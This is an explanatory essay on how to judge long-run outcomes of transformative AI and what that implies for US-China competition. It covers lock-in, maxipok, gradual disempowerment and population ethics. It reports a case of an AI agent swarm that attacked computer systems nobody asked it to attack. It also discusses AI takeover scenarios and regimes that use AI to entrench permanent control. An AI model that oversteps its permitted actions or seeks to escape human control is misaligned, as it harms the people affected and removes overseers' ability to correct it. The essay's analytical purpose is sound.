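# What counts as a good long-run outcome from transformative AI, and what that implies for competition between states

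## The question and the concepts it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Philosophers, economists and strategists use different tests to judge how well such a change turns out. Some ask only whether humanity survives. Others ask how close the world comes to the best it could have been, who shares in the gains, whether later generations can still change course, or which political system prevails. The choice of test matters in arguments about competition between states, especially the United States and China, because a government that wants to reach advanced AI first must have some view of what it would gain by doing so.

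In one possible future, a single government controls AI far more capable than any human, everyone is rich and healthy, and nobody can ever remove the government. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a regime could work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The government writes a constitution, trains an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and puts that AI in charge of automated police and soldiers. It keeps copies of the AI in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later systems have not drifted from its goals. The same technology might keep the ruler alive indefinitely by ending ageing or copying the ruler's mind into software. The regime could also design new people, biological or digital, to approve of it, and then it would not need to watch them.

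Whether this outcome is good depends on the standard used to judge it. It passes a bare test of survival and does well on any test that looks only at health and income. A person who thinks a good future must leave room to correct mistakes will call it a disaster, however rich everyone is. A person who cares about fair shares will want to know whether power is one of the things to be shared, and others will ask whose government it is and what the constitution contains. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) start from this disagreement in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They decline to defend one standard and instead ask how the prospect of superintelligent AI should shift the priorities of people who hold different ones.

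An outcome here means the lasting condition of the world after the transition, not the transition's first effects. A criterion is a test for ranking one outcome above another.

### How large and how fast a change

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons would qualify if it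 became powerful enough to drive such a transition itself. AI could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change the definition of transformative AI requires. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

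Superintelligence, the strongest case, is AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) suggests setting the threshold at AI that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Singularity" has several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. If AI systems that design AI take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, taken from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a machine better than humans at designing machines will design a better one still,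 which will do the same in turn.

A singularity in the practical sense is a short period in which AI improves AI and technology advances too fast for human institutions to keep up. For questions about governments, the important part is the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would think no faster, but they would have a tenth of the time for each decision. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), cite sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production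 before they change anything.

### Decisive advantage and lock-in

If AI improves itself quickly, a country that starts a few months ahead may finish far ahead. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Nick Bostrom had an AI in mind as the holder when he defined the phrase in 2014, but writers on security now apply it to states. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes the ability to "sustain that position indefinitely". The most direct use of such a lead would be to shut down every other country's AI programme by force. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), this would make the leading country's dominance permanent.

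It is far from clear that anyone could get such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that present cybersecurity cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing an AI model. A rival that can steal the leader's model, and has the skill to use and improve it, never falls very far behind. This objection holds only while security remains that weak, and a leader that feared theft would have strong reason to improve it.

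Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Reversal may still be possible in principle, as with the ruler in the opening example, who could resign tomorrow but never will. MacAskill therefore dislikes definitions based on whether escape is possible. The best definition he knows, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is based on uncertainty. Under it, a feature of the world is locked in after a given moment if it could have turned out in many ways in the long run before that moment, but in far fewer afterward. A society can therefore keep changing and still be locked in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the dominant country's system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but it could still matter which country had become dominant.

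Without lock-in, there would be little point in judging political outcomes over the very long run. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and foreign rivals or new inventions upset whatever they have built. Forethought's essay argues against the view, common among people who think about the distant future, that the effects of most present choices fade in this way, with extinction as the exception. Advanced AI might remove each of these causes of change, and rule could become permanent gradually. A government sure of ten years in power can use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

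He also estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is one philosopher's judgement and nobody could check it, but the ten-twenty-forty argument does not depend on it. There may be little time to use that argument. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect artificial general intelligence, which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, within a decade.

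### Wellbeing and the number of lives

The citizens of the permanent regime are rich and healthy, but their lives still may not go well. *Well-Being*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the three main kinds of theory about what makes a life go well.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, and by that measure the citizens may be doing very well. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in. Desire theorists say that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The regime passes this test too if it has designed its citizens to want what it provides, but passing that way seems suspect. The encyclopedia gives a milder case, in which an orphan raised in a monastery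 chooses to stay because he has no conception of any other life. On objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If autonomy is on the list, as some of these theorists hold, the citizens lack something that wealth cannot replace.

Advanced AI could also change how many lives there are. It might make it possible to settle other star systems, and to create digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that may have experiences or interests that count morally. Comparing worlds of different sizes takes a further principle. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives the two that matter most here as formulas. On the total view, the value of a world is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing:

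V = n × w

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, α, for each person, so that an extra life improves the world only if it rises above that threshold:

V = n × (w − α)

Suppose one world has ten billion people at wellbeing 50, and another has a trillion people at wellbeing 1, where life is barely worth living. On the total view, the worlds score 500 billion and 1,000 billion, so the second is better. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. If we subtract a critical level of 2 from each person's wellbeing, the scores become 480 billion and minus 1,000 billion, and the order reverses. Oddly, though, adding many people whose lives are worth living but fall below the critical level can then count as worse than adding a few people whose lives are miserable.

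Greaves also surveys the other theories and finds a serious objection to each. The total and critical-level views still deserve special attention for questions about the future. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider someone who is unsure which theory is right and weighs each by how likely it seems. As the number of lives at stake grows, these two views come to dominate that person's choices, even if they seem improbable.

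### Five scenarios

Most of the literature is about some version of five situations.

- AI takeover. Systems that humans do not control end up running the world, and humanity dies out or lives on without power. MacAskill observes that the AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Someone who calls takeover bad for the long run is therefore judging that civilisation worse than a human one, and not just preferring something to nothing.
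- Dominance by one state. The opening example is an extreme case; an elected government or a bloc of allies could hold the same position. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger alongside the AI kind.
- Several rival powers. No one gets far enough ahead to dominate, perhaps because of theft, or because defence is easier than attack. This too could last indefinitely. If star systems are easy to hold and hard to conquer, whoever settles them first may keep them.
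- A consortium. A single international project builds transformative AI in place of competing national ones. It would remove the race between its members, but a worldwide institution also has no outside competitor to push it to change.
- A decision not to build. Chalmers allowed in 2010 that people might judge a singularity to be a bad thing and prevent the research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when states would choose this out of self-interest, and finds room for a moratorium once the expected cost of losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected gain from supremacy. The room looks small at present, though there are signs of a shift.

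One scenario can lead to another. A moratorium may break down into rivalry, and rivalry may end with one state dominant. The scenarios also describe who holds power, but not how well people live. A dominant state could be kind or cruel, and a consortium could lock in bad values as firmly as a dictator could.

### How good and how likely

Arguments about which country should lead in AI often merge the question of how good a given future would be with the question of how likely each competitor is to bring it about. Expected value separates the two by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states, A and B, are competing, and outcomes are scored from 0 (worthless) to 1 (about the best that could happen).

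- A leads: 70% chance of a future worth 0.6, 30% chance of an AI takeover worth 0. Expected value 0.42.
- B leads: 90% chance of a future worth 0.5, 10% chance of an AI takeover worth 0. Expected value 0.45.

A would build the better world if it kept control of its AI, but B taking the lead still has the higher expected value. Two people could agree on the value of every outcome in the example and still disagree about who should lead, because they differ on how careful A is. They could also agree on all the probabilities and disagree because one of them puts more weight on political freedom. Evidence about safety practices might settle the first dispute, but it wouldn't help settle the second.

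The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four difficulties for expected value: infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, probabilities too vague to express as single numbers, and aversion to risk. Risk aversion bears directly on competition between states. A cautious government might much prefer a certain quarter of the world's power to a one-in-four chance of all of it, even though both give the same expected share.

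The probabilities are also harder to estimate than the example suggests, because "A leads" does not fully describe an outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that a state which won the race might not stay stable at home, and cites research on how a small group, or even one person with millions of superintelligent systems, could use AI to seize power. Forecasting an American-led or Chinese-led world therefore also requires forecasting who will be running the leading country by then.

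## The view that survival and human control come first

Some people judge outcomes first by whether humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI and keeps control of its own future. They can agree that wealth, freedom and fair shares also matter. But they think nothing makes up for extinction or loss of control, and that most other failures leave someone alive to fix them.

Extinction is permanent, whereas a country can recover from a famine or a dictatorship because some of its people survive. Almost every moral view also condemns extinction. Hedonists would object to the loss of all future pleasure, desire theorists to the loss of everything people want, and objective-list theorists to the loss of knowledge and friendship. Someone who cares only about people alive today would object because it would kill all of them. An American who fears Chinese dominance and a Chinese official who fears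 American dominance would both lose what they were trying to protect. There are a few exceptions, including one that MacAskill and Guive Assadi mention in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. If there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, preventing extinction could on average make the future worse.

But survivors could not correct their mistakes under a permanent regime or alongside AI systems that nobody can switch off, so holders of this view usually prioritize human control as well as survival.

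### Maxipok

Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. In "Astronomical Waste" he argued that people who judge outcomes by total wellbeing across all lives, and who are neutral about risk, should make preventing such a catastrophe "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

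The argument depends on how long the future could be. Suppose a civilisation that survives this century could flourish for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth ten million years of flourishing in expectation, while getting the benefits of AI a decade sooner would be worth at most ten years. By this arithmetic, almost any delay is acceptable if it makes survival slightly more likely, and a lead of a few years over a rival country is worth very little in itself.

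To compare two policies by this rule, a government would only have to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe (often nicknamed "p(doom)") under each and choose the one with the lower probability. It would not have to weigh liberty against income or decide how good the surviving world would be.

MacAskill and Assadi show what the single number leaves out in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if the world avoids it, and give catastrophe a value of 0. If 0 marks the status quo and 1 marks some new policy, the policy changes expected value by

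ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The term before the plus sign is the policy's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the term after it is the "trajectory impact", the gain or loss from changing how good the surviving world is. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

In their example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the value of the surviving world starts at 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the policy does more harm than good, even though following Maxipok would mean adopting it.

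This result depends heavily on the low starting risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and the world government would halve it, with the same 5% loss of value. The existential impact is now 0.1 and the trajectory impact −0.045, so maxipok gives the right answer. People who think that AI is very likely to kill everyone can therefore use the rule without worrying much about its flaws, at least while there is still a large risk to remove.

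At lower levels of risk, defenders of maxipok need a reason to ignore trajectory impact. Bostrom's reason was that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. If all surviving civilisations end up about equally good, only the odds of survival are worth changing. Bostrom suggested that many good enough civilisations would drift toward the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it.

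Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a fairly low ceiling, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. This has some intuitive support. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion free and happy people living on a restored Earth and beyond, and admit that no better future seems worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. They still reject Dichotomy, partly because rival groups may divide up the resources of space and use them in very different ways. If the United States and China both lasted as great powers and settled different star systems, the value of the future would depend on how much each held and what each did with it.

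### What the definition hides

Bostrom's definition refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and nobody can say that this potential has been lost without some idea of what is desirable. Maxipok therefore only postpones the question of what makes a future good.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might take over and conserve humans as people have conserved giant pandas. If the AI's civilisation had almost no value, this would be an existential catastrophe even though humans survived. Conversely, humans might die out but leave intelligent successors that flourish. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to human beings, so this need not count as one. The answer depends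 on whether digital minds have experiences and how much those experiences matter.

The permanent regime with rich and healthy citizens is also hard to classify. Forethought counts a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe, but a hedonist who believed the citizens were happy might call it an OK outcome. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI takeover and a permanent regime of this kind each have a 10% chance. One could report a 10% probability of catastrophe and the other 20%, because only the second counts the regime as a catastrophe. Unless a survey specifies which outcomes to count, experts' answers will reflect their moral judgements as well as their forecasts.

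A government can justify beating a rival as a form of existential safety if it counts permanent rule by the rival's political system as a loss of humanity's potential. That may be the right judgement about some regimes, but it is a political judgement, and the wide agreement that extinction is bad does not support it.

### From takeover to gradual disempowerment

Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could instead lose influence, and eventually control, step by step as AI takes over the work institutions need them for. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in a piece of the same title, stresses that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming or seeking power.

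The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People control them explicitly by voting and by choosing what to buy. But a government also needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company needs workers. This dependence gives people influence beyond these explicit controls, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do the work, the dependence ends. Elections might continue, but a state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to care about the results.

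Losses in one area then cause losses in others. Whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people hold a shrinking share of power but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Relative disempowerment could be pleasant for years, and people who are getting richer may see little reason to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues call the end point an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its influence.

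Competition between states speeds this up. A country that keeps people in charge of its factories, ministries and armed forces acts more slowly and spends more than a country that hands more of them over to AI, so it falls behind. Governments that fear their rivals will feel pressure to hand over more too. On this account, a country's people could lose control of it even if it won the race for AI. Restraint by only the cautious countries may not help much, because the strongest states could then be those whose citizens have the least influence.

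It is uncertain whether gradual disempowerment would end in a permanent loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or failing governments could interrupt the investment and chip production that further progress depends on. The process might then stall while people still had enough influence to reverse it.

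The concept of existential catastrophe has broadened so much that a single probability can now cover both the death of everyone and a slow loss of bargaining power by people who are still alive and possibly rich. The case for putting survival first drew much of its strength from the fact that almost nobody wants extinction. People agree much less about gradual disempowerment, especially in its comfortable stages, and some might willingly trade influence for wealth.

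### A race without a national winner

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, holds that if nobody can control superintelligence, it makes no difference whether Americans or Chinese build it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement begins with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns of "the deaths of all people".

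MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that would treat the two leading countries alike and keep today's safe applications available. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. About 30 models had already exceeded ten times that limit by 2025, so neither country could go on building models like those it already had. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. As a last resort, members could use cyber or military force against facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that building machines that go rogue is in no one's interest, but recognises that states want the real benefits of AI and fear falling behind.

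People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even then. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also warn that the competition could drive humanity "off a cliff".

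All of this depends on how likely loss of control is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building an uncontrollable superintelligence is the same as firing it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with. If its rival secretly builds superintelligence and controls it reasonably well, the country that held back has lost. The post concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%. That threshold cannot be the same for everyone, because it depends on how bad losing to the rival would be.

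So which country wins can matter even to someone who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe. One country may be more likely than another to keep control of its AI, or permanent rule by one of them may itself count as a catastrophe.

### Whether a careful leader lowers the risk

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He opposes a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also believes that a leading company can lead others to act more responsibly. He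 reports that when job candidates told Anthropic's competitors they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, the competitors became much more interested in that practice.

Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he estimates that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He was alarmed because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

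Amodei's argument holds only if AI can be built safely. He believes it can, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". MIRI expects present methods to lead to catastrophe whoever uses them, so in its view a more careful builder using the same methods would not help much. Both sides want humanity to survive, but they disagree about this technical question, which nobody has settled for systems far more capable than people.

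A careful leader also needs a large enough lead to slow down without losing it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has such a lead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. But Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up everyone else, which reduces the time its lead provides.

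The leader must also stay in control of what it builds. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant. This question is harder to answer if AI is expected to give the leader a decisive advantage than if it is expected to give only a moderate one.

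Finally, rivals have to tolerate the leader. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Beijing dismissed his plan, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A Chinese company or official could make the same case for a Chinese lead, and if each government believed it was the careful one, both could speed up in the name of safety.

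## The future measured against the best achievable one

A world could avoid every existential catastrophe and still turn out much worse than it might have been. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity probably stands to lose more in this way than through extinction. He thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is "in the same ballpark" of priority as ensuring survival, and that far fewer people are working on it.

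### A scale built from gambles

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, compares futures on a scale where extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of all the ways things could go, so humanity could reach it, but only with extraordinary luck or skill. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is "near-best", or a "eutopia".

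Comparisons with gambles set the values between 0, for extinction, and 1, for a best feasible future. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This method comes from expected utility theory and works only for moral views that can compare every pair of gambles and rank them consistently.

The numbers measure how close a future comes to the best achievable one, so a low score does not mean that anyone is miserable. A future worth 0.1 could be far better than the present. But the definition also implies that if a wonderful world is worth only 0.5, a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than having that world for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitive, and they devote most of their essay to arguing that wonderful worlds could nevertheless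 score that low.

Both ends of the scale are slightly imprecise. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary of the essay, the reader OscarD asked whether the luckiest 0.01% of futures might be worth far more than 1. He also pointed out that humanity could die out in agony or fade away contentedly over a million years, and that these outcomes are unlikely to have the same value. MacAskill conceded that the wording should have been "near-term extinction", and that an exact zero would need a very specific description.

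### Survival times flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

EV = S × F

S ("Surviving") is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and F ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if the world avoids it. They correspond to P and K in the argument against maxipok.

MacAskill's example, which he describes as close to his own views, sets the chance of survival (S) at 0.8 and the expected value of a surviving future, as a fraction of the best achievable one (F), at 0.1. The expected value overall is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as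 much good as removing all the risk.

The two gains add up to 0.74, but the world in the example is 0.92 short of the best achievable future. The remaining 0.18 comes only from solving both problems. Survival looks like a small problem in the example because the future it would preserve has so little value. If a society had already made its future excellent, guaranteeing its survival would add 0.2, ten times as much as before.

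For other numbers, the ratio is the odds of survival divided by the odds of flourishing:

ratio = [S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

With S at 95% and F at 5%, the ratio is 361, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. If F is 10%, the ratio is still 9 at a 50% risk of catastrophe, and catastrophe has to be more than 90% likely before it becomes the larger problem. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the series, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. He cites lower figures, including forecasts of 1% and 4% for extinction this century and the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe of all kinds. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, objected in a comment on the post that nobody who looks at the problem in detail can put the risk below 10%. MacAskill replied that his example assumes 20% and that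 his own figure is only a little lower.

So people who disagree widely about the danger of AI can accept the argument, provided they agree that F is low, which is much harder to establish.

### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "common-sense utopia" for a world like the one MacAskill and Assadi imagine, where a hundred billion free and happy people live on a restored Earth and beyond. They can choose among many cultures, science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. Someone with relaxed liberal views, who mainly wants people to be able to live as they like, would call this world at least mostly great.

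Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it, partly because of the moral record of past and present societies. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. On nearly every moral outlook, most people today tolerate some enormous failing. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, and a devout believer sees most of humanity following the wrong faith or none. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery. These outlooks cannot all be right, but on almost any of them, a society can lose much of its value through one flaw that its members barely notice.

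Wealth might fix some of these failings, so Moorhouse and MacAskill look for flaws that could persist in a rich world where people get most of what they want for themselves.

A future could fall far short of the best achievable one by being too small. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them, but the people in that solar system would not miss those who never lived. A future could also strike the wrong balance between population size and wellbeing. On the total view, a small population with superb lives may achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible with the same resources, while on a critical-level view the mistake could be to create many people whose wellbeing is below the critical level.

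Theories of wellbeing that agree today could also disagree in the future. Hedonists and objective-list theorists both think that better health and more money help people. But a civilisation that can design new beings could fill the world with creatures that feel constant bliss and do nothing else, which a hedonist might consider close to ideal and an objective-list theorist might consider almost worthless. Digital minds make such moral disagreements more important, since they could greatly outnumber humans, and either owning them or giving them the vote would be a disaster on some moral views.

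Then someone has to divide up space. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few owners may end up with nearly everything. Equal shares would give star systems to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left alone, but anyone who prefers inhabited planets to barren ones would consider that a huge waste. Another of the essay's many examples is a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

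Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most of these issues, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. They do not say which answers are right.

### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may work more like a product of separate goods than a sum, so a world could do well on most of them without doing well overall. They compare this to a person who has good health, money and friends but suffers from severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the average person's than to that of someone with the same advantages and no depression.

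Their toy model gives a future N factors, each an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

If a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only 0.066, even though its average score is 0.74. Each factor averages one half, so the expected value of a future with N factors is (½)^N. For five factors that is 1/32, or about 0.03. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% of a very good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile here, although they define a best feasible future by the 99.99th. By that stricter definition, the best feasible future has a value of about 0.64, the average future is worth about 5% of it, and only about six futures in a thousand are mostly great.

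MacAskill's 10% for F roughly reflects this reasoning, but the model does not measure anything. Its result depends mostly on the number of factors, with an expected value of 0.25 for two factors and 0.001 for ten. Nobody has counted the factors, and some of the issues on the list may matter much less than others. The model shows how a world can do well on nearly everything and still be worth little, but it gives no reason to believe that the real figure is 5% rather than 25%.

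### Linear and bounded views

The other argument for a low F rests on examining moral theories one at a time. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if, by its standards, a mostly-great future is very unlikely (under 1%, say) unless people seriously try to bring about the best outcomes. Under an "easygoing" theory, many futures are nearly as good as the best one. They conclude that almost every plausible theory is fussy.

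Moorhouse and MacAskill start with theories on which achievable value grows in proportion to resources, such as total utilitarianism. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these theories an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best achievable value. Filling the other galaxies would not be enough to reach the best achievable future either, because some uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all follow distributions in which a few cases are far larger than the rest, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the same of the value of experiences. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, but the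 argument requires only a large gap between the best uses of resources and typical ones.

Linear theories also have an awkward implication, since they favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would see this as a reason to think that value has an upper limit, which seems as if it should make a great future easier to reach.

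Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an upper limit on value usually does not make a near-best future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total, and a tiny stretch of any smooth curve is almost a straight line, so the theory behaves like a linear one. A theory avoids this only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is fairly low.

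It then matters how the theory combines good and bad things. One option is to count them separately:

V = f(goods) − f(bads)

Here f rises toward a maximum of 1. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star already reaches 0.5. A civilisation flourishing across 10²² stars would then come very close to 1. But if it devoted just one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, that would be one star system's worth, and f(bads) would be 0.5. Subtracting this from the value of the goods leaves at most 0.5, so the future would not be mostly great even though almost all of its resources were used well.

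The alternative is to subtract first:

V = f(goods − bads)

This theory is easygoing, since large amounts of good can make up for some bad. It also implies, strangely, that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out a much larger amount of happiness, adding one happy star system would make the future mostly great. OscarD proposed avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had suggested a theory of this type, and that it has other problems, including that it might make near-term extinction look desirable.

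The argument works by ruling out rival theories, so it is only as strong as the objections to them. Someone who finds the star-system oddity easier to accept than betting a guaranteed utopia on a 0.001% chance can reasonably keep an easygoing view.

Averaging across moral theories does not settle whether common-sense utopia is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives a third of their confidence to a linear theory that values common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and a third to each of two bounded theories that value it at 0.8. The average is 0.53, which counts as mostly great, but this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it makes a moral theory's weight depend on beliefs about the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise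 that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, and under this method the discovery would have cut the linear theory's influence a billionfold.

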